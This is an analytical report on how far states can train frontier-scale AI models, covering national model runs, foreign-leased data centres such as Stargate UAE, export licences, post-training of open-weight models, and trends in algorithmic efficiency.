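The ministry is considering a separate project to build a frontier-level model. In August it was still reviewing how the project would relate to the contest and to another government programme on artificial general intelligence, and whether the contest should continue after its third round. It had not announced a budget or a number of chips. The teams have different ambitions: LG wants to compete with the leading global models, SK Telecom emphasises results that other Korean organisations can use, and Upstage plans to reach the public through Daum and add more Asian languages.

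### The Gulf, India, Japan and the European Union

The United Arab Emirates came closest to the frontier, with Falcon 180B in 2023. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, trained the model on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon. The run took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth below the factor-of-five mark of 4.2 × 10²⁴, which is a fifth of GPT-4's estimated compute. That gap is well within the uncertainty of the GPT-4 estimate. The institute ranked the model behind GPT-4. It later trained much smaller models, and the largest of its Falcon-H1 series, from 2025, has 34 billion parameters.

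Another Abu Dhabi institution, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, trained K2-V2 from scratch in 2025. With 70 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens, it took slightly more compute than Falcon 180B. By then, however, the largest run had grown by a factor of more than 20, and K2-V2 used about 1 per cent as much. (The university's first K2 Think was an adaptation of an Alibaba model.)

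India's results are small relative to the computing time it has offered. Sarvam, the startup building the national model, released two models in early 2026, with 105 billion and 30 billion parameters. It trained the larger on 12 trillion tokens, with about 10 billion parameters active on each token, and the smaller on 16 trillion, with about 2.4 billion active. Pretraining the two took about 10²⁴ FLOP, only about 4 per cent of the roughly 2.6 × 10²⁵ that Sarvam's reported award could have supplied. Experiments, post-training and idle chips could each account for part of the rest. BharatGen, a government-funded group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has released a smaller model with 17 billion parameters.

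In Japan, the National Institute of Informatics led the training of LLM-jp-3 172B on 2.1 trillion tokens, using public money and rented cloud GPUs. Training took 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than A.X K1 took a year later, because the model uses all 172 billion parameters for every token.

The European Union has mostly supported smaller models trained on public machines. Training EuroLLM-22B, which covers all the Union's official languages, took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP on Spain's MareNostrum 5, less than a tenth of the compute used for Apertus. France's Lucie 7B is smaller still and was also trained on a state-owned machine. Germany's recent bilingual model was instead trained on up to 512 B200s in a commercial data centre in Munich. Europe has far more public computing power than these runs used, but has divided it among many projects.

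### Able models at a shrinking share of the frontier

The main argument that training capacity is spreading is that these models needed little compute. A thousand H100s could pretrain Motif 3 in about two months at 20 per cent utilisation, the rate expected for a run like Apertus. At roughly $32,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building, such a cluster would cost about $32 million, which many of the governments that have announced AI projects could afford. A young company with no earlier frontier model used this much compute to reach tenth place in the world, which makes it hard to argue that only the United States and China can train good models.

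South Korean companies have also repeated their success, though they are unusually experienced. SK Telecom and Upstage each trained two generations of large models within about a year, and both companies' models improved a great deal.

The table does not support the stronger claim that states are approaching frontier scale. Its largest run, Apertus, used 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A run within a factor of five of today's frontier would need 2 × 10²⁶, about 30 times as much. State-backed runs have also grown little. Falcon 180B used more compute in 2023 than any of the four models from 2026, while the largest run in the world became nearly 50 times bigger. The newer state-backed models are far better because methods and data have improved, but the leading laboratories also benefit from better methods.

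States could manage larger runs than these. SK Telecom, for example, trained A.X K2 on about a twentieth as many GPUs as the South Korean government had bought by late 2026. Using all of a state's GPUs on a single model could raise the compute for a national run by a factor of ten or more, but no state in the table has yet shown that it can complete such a run.

### Failed and secret runs

Technical reports describe runs that succeeded, because a developer whose model breaks down after two months, or performs too badly to release, has little reason to publish the details. The published record therefore makes large-scale training look easier and cheaper than it is. The Apertus 1.5 accounts suggest how much computing time can go into work outside the final run.

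Secrecy, by contrast, can make the record understate what states have trained. A defence ministry could train a model secretly, and a company might withhold its best system for commercial reasons. Larger runs are harder to hide because they need more hardware. A few thousand chips, enough to train another Apertus, draw about 6 megawatts and would be very easy to overlook. A run within a factor of five of the frontier would need about 65,000 H100s drawing some 90 megawatts, and satellites could photograph their cooling equipment. A third state could therefore have secretly trained a model as large as any in the table, but it would have had much more trouble hiding one near the frontier.

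## National data centres leased to foreign laboratories

The largest AI clusters planned outside the United States and China are far bigger than any machine a government has used to train a national model, and several are for foreign tenants. Whether such a site adds to the host's own training capacity depends on contracts, export licences and ownership records, which the partners have published only in part.

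### Location, ownership and control

A state may have chips on its soil, own chips, or control them, meaning that it decides which jobs they run. A government can tax chips on its soil, inspect them or cut their power. An owner can sell its chips, but may have leased them out for years. To train a large model, a state needs control of thousands of chips for months, which it can have without owning any. The table gives four examples.

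| Cluster | Owner of the chips | Who decides what runs |
|---|---|---|
| Alps, Switzerland | The state | The national supercomputing centre |
| India's national pool | Private cloud companies | The government, by approving users |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | Probably G42, an Emirati company | OpenAI |
| Sines campus, Portugal | Nscale, a British company | Microsoft |

India owns few of the chips in its compute pool but could still assign thousands of them to Sarvam, whereas Portugal has no evident say over the chips at Sines.

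### Who owns and who uses Stargate UAE

In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and American companies would help operate it. Its computing power was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies).

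Stargate UAE is the campus's first cluster, with a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt and a cost of $30 billion. G42 (2025) says it is building the cluster for OpenAI. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. Middle East AI News, a trade newsletter, reports in *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales* that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first 200 megawatts.

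G42 could own every chip in the first phase without breaking an American promise about chip ownership in the UAE. The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the country. G42 was to receive a fifth of all shipments, which could reach 500,000 chips a year. At that ceiling, its share would be 100,000 chips, or about 250,000 H100-equivalents if they are Blackwells. Epoch AI expects the first phase to hold 253,000 H100-equivalents, so owning all of it would use about a full year of G42's quota on a cluster for OpenAI.

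That fifth is a share of chips shipped to the country and does not entitle Emirati users to a fifth of Stargate's computing time. The partners' announcements give no figure for local use. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. The country would need access to OpenAI's models for this, but not the right to train its own.

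### What was running in autumn 2026

Stargate UAE was probably not running. Epoch AI's entry, updated on 23 November 2026, shows no capacity in operation and projects 200 megawatts for December. The entry is weaker evidence than its date suggests, because Epoch AI's latest satellite image is from November 2025, when two buildings were partly complete. Epoch AI estimated the opening date by comparing those buildings with a similar data centre in the emirate of Ajman that was itself more than a year late.

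News reports from the autumn fit that estimate. The first 200 megawatts are due by the end of the year, according to a September Reuters story in the Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), and EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), from late October. Data Center Map, an industry directory, had listed them for the third quarter. The most optimistic figure is from the UAE Embassy, an interested party, whose *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* promises 500 megawatts at the campus in 2026. The embassy also reports that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the country by May, but does not say how many or for which site.

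War has changed the plans for the rest of the campus. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters' sources expect the first phase to go ahead with added protection and the remaining capacity to be split among several sites around the country, some perhaps underground. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned. Splitting up the later phases would make them safer but less useful for a single large training job.

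### What the American licences require

Until July 2026, G42 needed American approval for its chip purchases. The most important approval came on 19 November 2025 (date from Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). It allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

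Even if each GB300 counts as a single GPU, 35,000 of them equal about 88,000 H100s. In 90 days of 8-bit training at 40 per cent utilisation, they could perform 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or half that at Alps's average utilisation. Both figures are within a factor of five of the 10²⁷ FLOP frontier. One licence therefore covered enough hardware for a near-frontier training run, provided G42 received all the chips, put them on one fast network and kept them for itself.

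The approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not specify. In January 2026 the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* recommended publishing them. The UAE embassy describes a voluntary monitoring system that G42 is piloting. It uses cryptography to track every job on a cluster and shows American partners in real time who is using the chips. If it works as described, G42 would find it very hard to start a large training run of its own without the US government noticing.

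In July 2026 the Commerce Department exempted three groups of buyers from the chip licences. The first is Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces but not state-owned companies or government contractors. The second is American AI companies on a published list, along with their subsidiaries. The third is two Emirati companies, which Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* identifies as G42 and Core42. These two must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their exemption, under the rule published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define what becoming an American company means.

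This deadline makes it harder to count G42's chips as Emirati. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of the company. The probable owner of the country's largest cluster would then no longer be an Emirati company. If the promise is not kept, G42's future purchases will again depend on a US government decision.

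Just Security argues that G42 can now buy millions of chips without the security conditions attached to earlier shipments. This is broadly right for G42 until April, but too strong for the UAE as a whole, because companies outside the three groups still need licences. Just Security also warned that the July rule removed limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres. A later rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies based in countries under American arms embargoes, including China. This limits which tenants a host can accept.

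The licence exemption for government agencies matters more for national training capacity than any clause about Stargate. An Emirati ministry can now buy advanced chips without a licence and run them itself, although American rules on prohibited uses still apply. The largest cluster the government is known to run for its own use has about 10,000 H100-equivalents, about 4% of the capacity of Stargate's first phase.

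### Saudi Arabia, Norway and Britain

Humain has announced more computing capacity than its first chip licence and its fundraising so far would support. Just Security reports that Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025 and that some government services reportedly use them. The company had discussed 600,000 chips over three years, 17 times the number in its first licence. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts, says it is on schedule despite the war, and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. At Epoch AI's estimate of about $38 billion per gigawatt, $2.5 billion would pay for about 66 megawatts, or about 1 per cent of the plan.

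In November 2025 Humain and xAI, its best-known prospective tenant, announced a data centre of about 500 megawatts in Saudi Arabia for xAI's use. As in Abu Dhabi, most of the computing power would go to an American developer, and the announcement specified no share for Saudi users.

OpenAI has also used the Stargate name for European projects. It announced Stargate Norway in July 2025, with a target of 100,000 Nvidia GPUs near Narvik by the end of 2026. Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker were to own the site jointly, and OpenAI was to be its first large customer. The announcement promised Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority access but did not specify how many GPU-hours they would get. Stargate UK, announced in September 2025, was much smaller. OpenAI said it would explore using up to 8,000 Nscale GPUs in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later, so that British customers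 could run its models in the UK. Both announcements described plans, so their chips should not be counted as running capacity.

### Who operates data centres outside the United States

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on foreign control. The researchers searched for data centre projects in 193 countries and found 775 in 123 of them, all outside the United States, representing $360 billion of existing and planned investment. They asked an AI search tool the same question about every country, then checked each entry by hand against news articles, government announcements and industry reports.

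Richardson and colleagues recorded who operates each project, because an operator's home government may have legal power over it abroad. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or sold cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Because few projects disclose their chips, they used investment as a stand-in for computing power.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
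|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run relatively few of the projects, but those projects account for about half of the investment. The largest uncertainty is the 36 per cent of investment with no identified operator. The American share is 48 per cent if none of that is American-run and 84 per cent if all of it is. Richardson and colleagues' total of 53 per cent for foreign operation is also slightly too high, because it includes Chinese companies running data centres in China. Without those, it is about 49 per cent.

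Their headline estimate is that the American government could claim legal authority over 76 per cent of the world's computing capacity. It starts with the 54 per cent located in the United States and adds 48 per cent of the rest:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76.

That 54 per cent covers large data centres of every kind. For AI, Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72 per cent of the compute added since 2022 is in the United States and 18 per cent is outside both the United States and China. If American companies operate 56 per cent of the compute outside both countries, the share that is in the United States or run by American companies elsewhere is 0.72 + 0.18 × 0.56, or about 82 per cent. This figure is rough because the operator data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf deals.

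Legal authority over an operator is much weaker than control of its chips. Richardson and colleagues stress that several governments can have claims on the same data centre, and that which claim prevails depends on enforcement and on whether the company cooperates. Stargate UAE would count as American-operated in their data even though G42 probably owns the chips. The study is good evidence that building data centres domestically often leaves a foreign government with a legal claim on the machines, but not of who would win a dispute over them.

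### What a host might gain

Power is the most durable benefit. According to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, the full Abu Dhabi campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. Power stations, cables and cooling stay behind when a tenant leaves, and the host could fill the buildings with its own chips. Just Security reports that before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States. A host with empty, powered buildings would skip most of that wait.

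The UAE's gain in operating skill is harder to assess. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reports that G42's subsidiary Khazna is developing the site. Emirati companies are therefore learning to build very large data centres. But if OpenAI and Oracle operate the cluster, their engineers will get most of the experience of keeping a huge training job running.

Hosting may also have given the UAE bargaining power. Fourteen months after the campus deal, Washington moved the country into the same export category as many long-standing US allies, and Just Security sees few visible concessions in return. But the rule also cites the UAE's help in the war with Iran and its investments in the United States, so it is unclear how much the campus contributed. The war has also weakened the UAE's position. Just Security calculates that a data centre there would earn less than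 one in America, assuming a six-month delay, higher construction costs and war insurance. This gives tenants a reason to go elsewhere.

### If a host took the chips

A government that wanted its own frontier model would be tempted to seize Stargate UAE's first phase. At 40 per cent utilisation, its 253,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days of 8-bit training, more than the working figure for the largest runs of 2026. A host government with guards at the site and control of the power supply could physically take the machines.

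Using the chips would be harder. OpenAI could delete its data and revoke the accounts and encryption keys that its staff use to run the cluster. The host would then have to rebuild the control software, probably without the suppliers' help, which the Swiss engineers needed repeatedly on the Alps supercomputer. The chips would probably keep working, and good training software is free to download, so a skilled team might manage the rebuild within months.

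Repairs would be a constant problem. The South Korean cluster of 504 GPUs had 17 failures in 55 days. At that rate, the 100,000 or so GPUs of Stargate's first phase would have about 60 failures a day. Many faults need only a restart, but the host would have to fix the rest with parts from working servers. The host would also lose its supply of new American chips. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, the seized cluster would fall behind by more than a factor of five in about fifteen months.

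A host that took the chips would not get OpenAI's models either. The tenant owns the weights (the trained parameters) and can keep them encrypted in storage, though copies must be in the chips' memory while a model runs. Just Security warns that weights in the Gulf may now be harder to protect from theft because the American government has less oversight there. Stealing them would let a state run a frontier model but would not help it train the next one.

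Waiting for the lease to end would be far less risky. If G42 owns the chips and remains Emirati, it could then assign them to a national project without breaking any contract. The value of doing so depends on the length of the lease, the conditions for ending it early and any right to renew, none of which the partners have published. After a three-year lease, the cluster could supply just over 1 per cent of the compute for a frontier run, about the share that Apertus had in 2025.

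## Post-training open-weight models as a cheaper route

A state without enough chips to pretrain a large model can download one pretrained by a foreign company and train it further. Some individual projects already receive enough computing time on public machines to do this. Developers in the United Arab Emirates, India and elsewhere have reported large gains on mathematics and programming tests, but how close their models come to the frontier depends mostly on the model they started from.

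### How reinforcement learning on checkable answers works

Post-training usually begins with fine-tuning, or training on examples of good answers, often ones that a stronger model has written. Reinforcement learning follows, on tasks such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code that must pass a set of tests. Each round has five steps:

1. One group of chips, the generators, runs the current model and writes several attempts at each problem, often 16.
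2. A program scores every attempt, for example 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the problem's average score from each attempt's score. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
4. A second group of chips, the trainers, adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.
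5. The trainers send the new parameters to the generators.

The model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves, because every attempt's score equals the average. Developers filter out many such problems, but often only after using compute on the attempts.

Generating attempts takes most of the chips. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the American start-up Prime Intellect's report on its model of the same name, describes using 44 servers as generators and 16 as trainers. A model generates one token at a time, and the chip has to read parameters from memory for each one, which leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle, whereas trainers can process all the tokens of a finished attempt at once. Generators also exchange little data while they run, so generation is easier than pretraining to spread over distant machines.

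Each round used 480 GPUs for about 1,500 seconds, or 200 GPU-hours, and produced 4,096 attempts at 256 problems. Each attempt used about three GPU-minutes.

### What developers have gained

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous in January 2025 with its R1 model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) cites DeepSeek's figure of 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning alone. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $200,000. But the reinforcement learning used only 3.75 per cent as much compute as pretraining, which implies about 2.7 million GPU-hours for the base model, so R1's low cost covered only the last stage of training.

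The table lists five later runs. MATH, like AIME, is a set of mathematics competition problems.

| Model | Base model | Reported scale | Example of a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Think, UAE, 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B | About 92,000 problems | AIME 2025: 72.1 to 77.7 per cent, after fine-tuning |
| Sarvam-M, India, 2025 | Mistral Small, 24 billion parameters | 3.7 million fine-tuning prompts | MATH: 69 to 81 per cent |
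| INTELLECT-3, United States, 2025 | Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air | 512 H200s for two months | AIME 2025: 88.0 per cent, against 82.0 for Z.ai's own version |
| K2 Think V2, UAE, 2026 | The UAE's own K2-V2, 70 billion parameters | About 250 updates | Artificial Analysis index: up 4 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, China, 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | "Substantially more" reinforcement learning than K3 | Artificial Analysis index: 44 to 55 |

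K2-Think comes from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university that also trained K2-V2. MBZUAI and G42 (2025) said in their launch announcement that the model outperformed flagship reasoning models 20 times its size. The published results support this only narrowly. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 68.0 per cent for the model on four mathematics tests, against 64.4 for DeepSeek V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek's model did better on three of the four tests, but the fourth supplies two-thirds of the questions.

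K2-Think also used one outside model to write a plan for each question and another to choose the best of three answers. Without these models, its average falls to 63.6 per cent, slightly below DeepSeek's. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the full system scored 71.1 per cent, compared with 86.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.

Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning added only about 5 per cent on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning. It added nearly 40 per cent when applied directly to the base model, but the result was still well below the fine-tuned model. A base model can apparently learn much of what reinforcement learning would teach it if it is trained to imitate a better model's answers.

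Sarvam-M is the best example of a gain that matters more to one country than to a frontier developer. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M* reports that the French base model lacked a basic understanding of whole numbers in Hindi. After post-training, its score on school mathematics problems in Indian languages written in Latin letters rose from 44 to 82 per cent, while its score on a broad English-language knowledge test fell from 88 to 87. Sarvam tested its model with step-by-step reasoning switched on, so some of the gain probably comes from longer answers.

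INTELLECT-3 had a harder baseline to exceed, because Z.ai, a Chinese company, had already post-trained the same base model. Prime Intellect's version scored higher than Z.ai's on all six reported tests, but Z.ai's later and larger GLM-4.6 scored higher than INTELLECT-3 on five of them. Much of the fine-tuning data was reasoning generated by DeepSeek's R1, so the project depended on open models from two Chinese companies.

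Later public projects have applied the method to base models they trained themselves. According to MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026), post-training reduced the model's hallucination rate on one test from 89 to 52 per cent and raised its score for reasoning over long documents from 33 to 53. For Switzerland's Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues report that switching on the reasoning mode raises the 8-billion-parameter version's mathematics scores by up to 20 points.

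Some of these gains may be narrower than they look. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open American model, for questions equivalent to those in common tests. It found matches for 78 per cent of the problems in one programming test, many of them reworded so that the usual filters miss them. Fine-tuning on such duplicates also improved scores on unseen questions from the same test. A model can therefore improve on one kind of test without improving similarly on other tasks.

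### How gains grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how reinforcement learning scales. They describe a model's success rate R after an amount of compute C with the formula

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where R₀ is the success rate at the start, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute that yields half the possible gain, and B the steepness of the curve. B was about 2 for their best recipe in one set of runs. At that value, doubling the compute from C_mid raises the share of the possible gain from 50 to 80 per cent. Doubling it again yields 94 per cent, and a third doubling 98 per cent.

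They fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. They also found that the ceiling depends on the method. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52 to 61 per cent. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a team that can afford only short trials may choose the wrong one.

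Starting from a stronger base model can save more compute than improving the training recipe. A larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, and its performance ceiling was much higher.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that scores usually level off only at amounts of compute far beyond the reach of teams with limited resources, and that these teams can use a simpler rule that each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points. If going from 100,000 to 200,000 GPU-hours adds two points, the next two points take another 200,000 GPU-hours and the two after that take 400,000. The rule forecast mathematics scores reliably up to twice the compute already used, but did less well on coding and planning. It fits the INTELLECT-3 run, where scores were still rising when training stopped.

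### What a million GPU-hours buys

One of Britain's million-GPU-hour awards on Isambard-AI would provide 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining at 40 per cent utilisation, about a fifth of the compute used to train Apertus 70B. At 20 per cent utilisation, the average on Alps, it would be just enough to pretrain a model like India's Sarvam 105B, with nothing left for failed runs or post-training.

The same award would support much more work in post-training. The whole INTELLECT-3 project, including trial runs, used 512 H200s for two months, or at most about 740,000 GPU-hours. The award would cover that with a quarter left over. It would also cover ten runs the size of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. At INTELLECT-3's rate of 200 GPU-hours per round, it would allow 5,000 rounds, or about 20 million scored attempts. Khatri and colleagues used newer chips, each about two and a half times as fast as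 an H100, so their entire study would take roughly a million H100-hours, about the full award.

A team can therefore make mistakes and start again, which a project with a million GPU-hours could not do when pretraining a large model. The chips are also easy to find, because a post-training run on 512 chips would use less than a tenth of Isambard-AI.

The best open models are harder to adapt than the ones in these examples. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 20 times as many as INTELLECT-3's base. Loading it at 8 bits per parameter takes five servers with eight H100s each. Training all of its parameters typically requires about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 45 terabytes in total. That is the memory of about 560 H100s, not counting working data. Methods that train only a small set of added parameters need far less. A national cluster could handle either approach, but the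 published national runs succeeded with much smaller models.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In 2023, open-weight models were far behind closed ones. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 on SemiAnalysis's combination of four tests. No open model passed GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o that December, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

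The best open-weight model is now Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models take to match scores that closed models have already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

The gap with the best closed models can change quickly. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index when it launched in October, three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Six weeks later, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on that index.

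Averages over longer periods are therefore more useful. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed by an average of 4 months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with secret ones. The secret tests are probably the better guide, since developers cannot train on their questions, even by accident. *What comes next with open models*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, gives a historical range of 6 to 18 months. A lag of 3 to 10 months fits most of the recent evidence.

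### Which models national projects start from

CNAS tracks about 63 government-backed model projects, of which 25 name the model they build on. Fourteen of these use Meta's Llama. Models from France's Mistral are the next most common, then Google's, then Alibaba's. Another 21 projects train their own models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024.

Most of the named projects thus start from a family that no longer leads, partly because many chose their base when Llama was the obvious option. An older model can also be good enough for their purpose. CNAS finds that most countries adapt open models to add national languages, local culture and specialist knowledge at a fraction of the cost of pretraining. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag is therefore a poor estimate of how far most existing national models are from the frontier.

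### Does this put many states near the frontier?

The case for post-training open-weight models is that anyone can download a model only months behind the best, post-training it takes less than a million GPU-hours, and dozens of governments own or can rent the few hundred chips required. If frontier scale is measured by what a model can do rather than by the compute used to train it, many states are already close.

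The argument is largely right about which models a state can use, but it is much weaker when applied to the models a state can make. A government that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro starts three months behind the frontier. To get closer, it would have to improve on the work of Moonshot's engineers. None of the national projects above has done this with a leading model, although INTELLECT-3 did it with a smaller one. More often, post-training has made a model better at something its developer neglected, as in Sarvam's work on Indian languages.

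Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best evidence that post-training can do more. Schock (2026) reports in *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* that it scored 11 points above Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index. Maier (2026) concludes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the two models share a base and differ mainly in post-training. But Moonshot used substantially more reinforcement-learning compute, across hundreds of kinds of task at once, so a team with a research award and a few collections of mathematics problems may not be able to achieve the same gain.

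Post-training is also growing fast at other leading developers. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4. If a developer pretrains with 10²⁷ FLOP and uses only DeepSeek's share of 3.75 per cent for reinforcement learning, that stage takes 3.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 26 of Britain's million-hour awards. The true share today is probably much higher. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that popular products may give closed developers another advantage, because they can train directly on users' feedback. A ministry with a few thousand users could not easily do the same.

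This route depends on companies that can change their terms. Kan and colleagues report that any business earning more than $20 million a year from serving models must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot to offer Kimi K3. This requirement would probably not affect a ministry running its own copy, but it could affect a national cloud company. Mistral Small's licence allows almost any use. Kan and colleagues also warn that a developer may stop releasing its models. States could keep the copies they had, but they might still be using a 2027 model in 2028.

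Closed developers may also have some influence over the supply. American companies accuse Chinese ones of distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), the commentator She Zongming reports Moonshot's reply that K3's gains came from its own design. He adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. This is weak evidence against the accusation, since Moonshot could have collected answers earlier. If the accusation is even partly true, better defences would slow progress in the open models that states rely on.

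South Korea's contest does not allow teams to take this route. The UAE and India tried it, then switched to their own base models. MBZUAI rebuilt K2 Think on K2-V2, which in MBZUAI's own tests was already nearly as good as the earlier K2 Think built on Alibaba's model. Sarvam AI's documentation page *Sarvam-M (Reasoning LLM)* marks Sarvam-M as withdrawn and directs users to Sarvam 105B. Both countries now depend less on a foreign company's decisions, but training their new base models took about 1 per cent of the compute used at the frontier, or less.

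## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

A state that buys no new chips can still train a better model each year, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. South Korea's Motif 3 (2026) took about a quarter of the pretraining compute of the UAE's Falcon 180B (2023) and is far more capable. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling fast enough, many states could soon train models as good as today's best. But the rate is very hard to measure, and central estimates range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year.

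### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the performance a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. It doubles when a new method reaches the same test score with half the compute. Researchers multiply physical compute by the efficiency gain to get "effective compute". The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, since most estimates also include gains from better training data.

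For years the standard estimate came from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on predicting standard collections of English text, and started from a known formula for a model's prediction error L:

L = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

P and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, E is the error that no amount of training removes, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that each year of progress had the same effect as enlarging P and D by fixed percentages, and fitted those percentages to the data. They found that the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, which most later work rounds to three.

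Extending their trend over 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. They warned against relying on that number because no comparison in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold.

### Newer estimates

Old tests become too easy for new models, which makes long trends hard to follow. To address this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. A model should score 50 per cent on a test whose difficulty equals its ability, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. The method's central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, according to Anson Ho's February 2026 review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's own best guess, for all stages of training together, is tenfold a year.

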